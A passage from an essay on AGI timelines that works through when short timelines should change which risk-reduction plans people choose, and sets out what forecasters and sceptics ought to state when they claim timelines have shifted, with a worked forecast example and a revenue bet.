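He still cares about the date because it affects which precautions people choose. He thinks that those who work on reducing the risk of extinction put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. A small calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose a quick plan is ready immediately and prevents 20% of the harm whenever AGI comes. A slow plan costs the same and prevents 60% of the harm, but it takes ten years to prepare and does nothing if AGI comes before then. If *p* is the probability that AGI comes within those ten years, the slow plan is better when:

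0.6 × (1 − *p*) > 0.2, which means *p* < 67%

Someone who moves from 20% to 50% on AGI within ten years has changed her mind a lot but should still choose the slow plan, while a move from 50% to 80% should make her switch. So a decision can depend on confident short timelines even when the case for doing *something* doesn't, and in such cases the demand for strong evidence is justified. Precautions can also do harm. If a country halted useful AI research for twenty years over a danger that was never real, people would lose any medicines that research might have produced. That potential loss raises the probability needed to justify the precaution.

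### What to ask of someone whose timeline has shortened

Someone who only wants to tell friends that AGI feels closer doesn't owe them a calculation. A commentator who wants other people to update as well should be able to tell them:

- what she means by AGI, exactly enough that people could later agree on whether it has arrived
- what she forecast before, with the date on which she said it
- what she observed that she hadn't expected, and why it would have been less likely if AGI were further off
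- what she could observe in the next year or two that would move her forecast back

For example, she might say that in January 2026 she gave a 20% chance to AI being able to do nine in ten office jobs by 2035, and that she now gives 35%. She had expected the time horizon to double every seven months, but it doubled every four. If it takes more than eight months to double during 2027, or if AI systems still can't run a small office for a month without help by the end of that year, she will go back to 20% or lower. Her listeners can then see that she considers the evidence about twice as likely if AI will reach that point by 2035 than if it won't, and decide whether they agree.

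The AI Futures Project comes close to this standard in its April 2026 update. It defined the automated coder, gave Kokotajlo's old and new medians, and listed the reasons for the change, so outsiders can separate the new evidence from the changes of method. Most claims that timelines are shortening include much less of this information, and people most often leave out what would change their minds back.

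Sceptics who want to persuade others have the same burden. The claim "Language models will never be truly intelligent" has no endpoint or date, so nobody can ever show that it was wrong. A critic of the argument from revenue made a claim that can be tested. He offered to bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027, roughly the level it would reach if the growth of the previous three years continued. If he loses, he will have been wrong that growth was about to slow down, though AGI may still be decades away.
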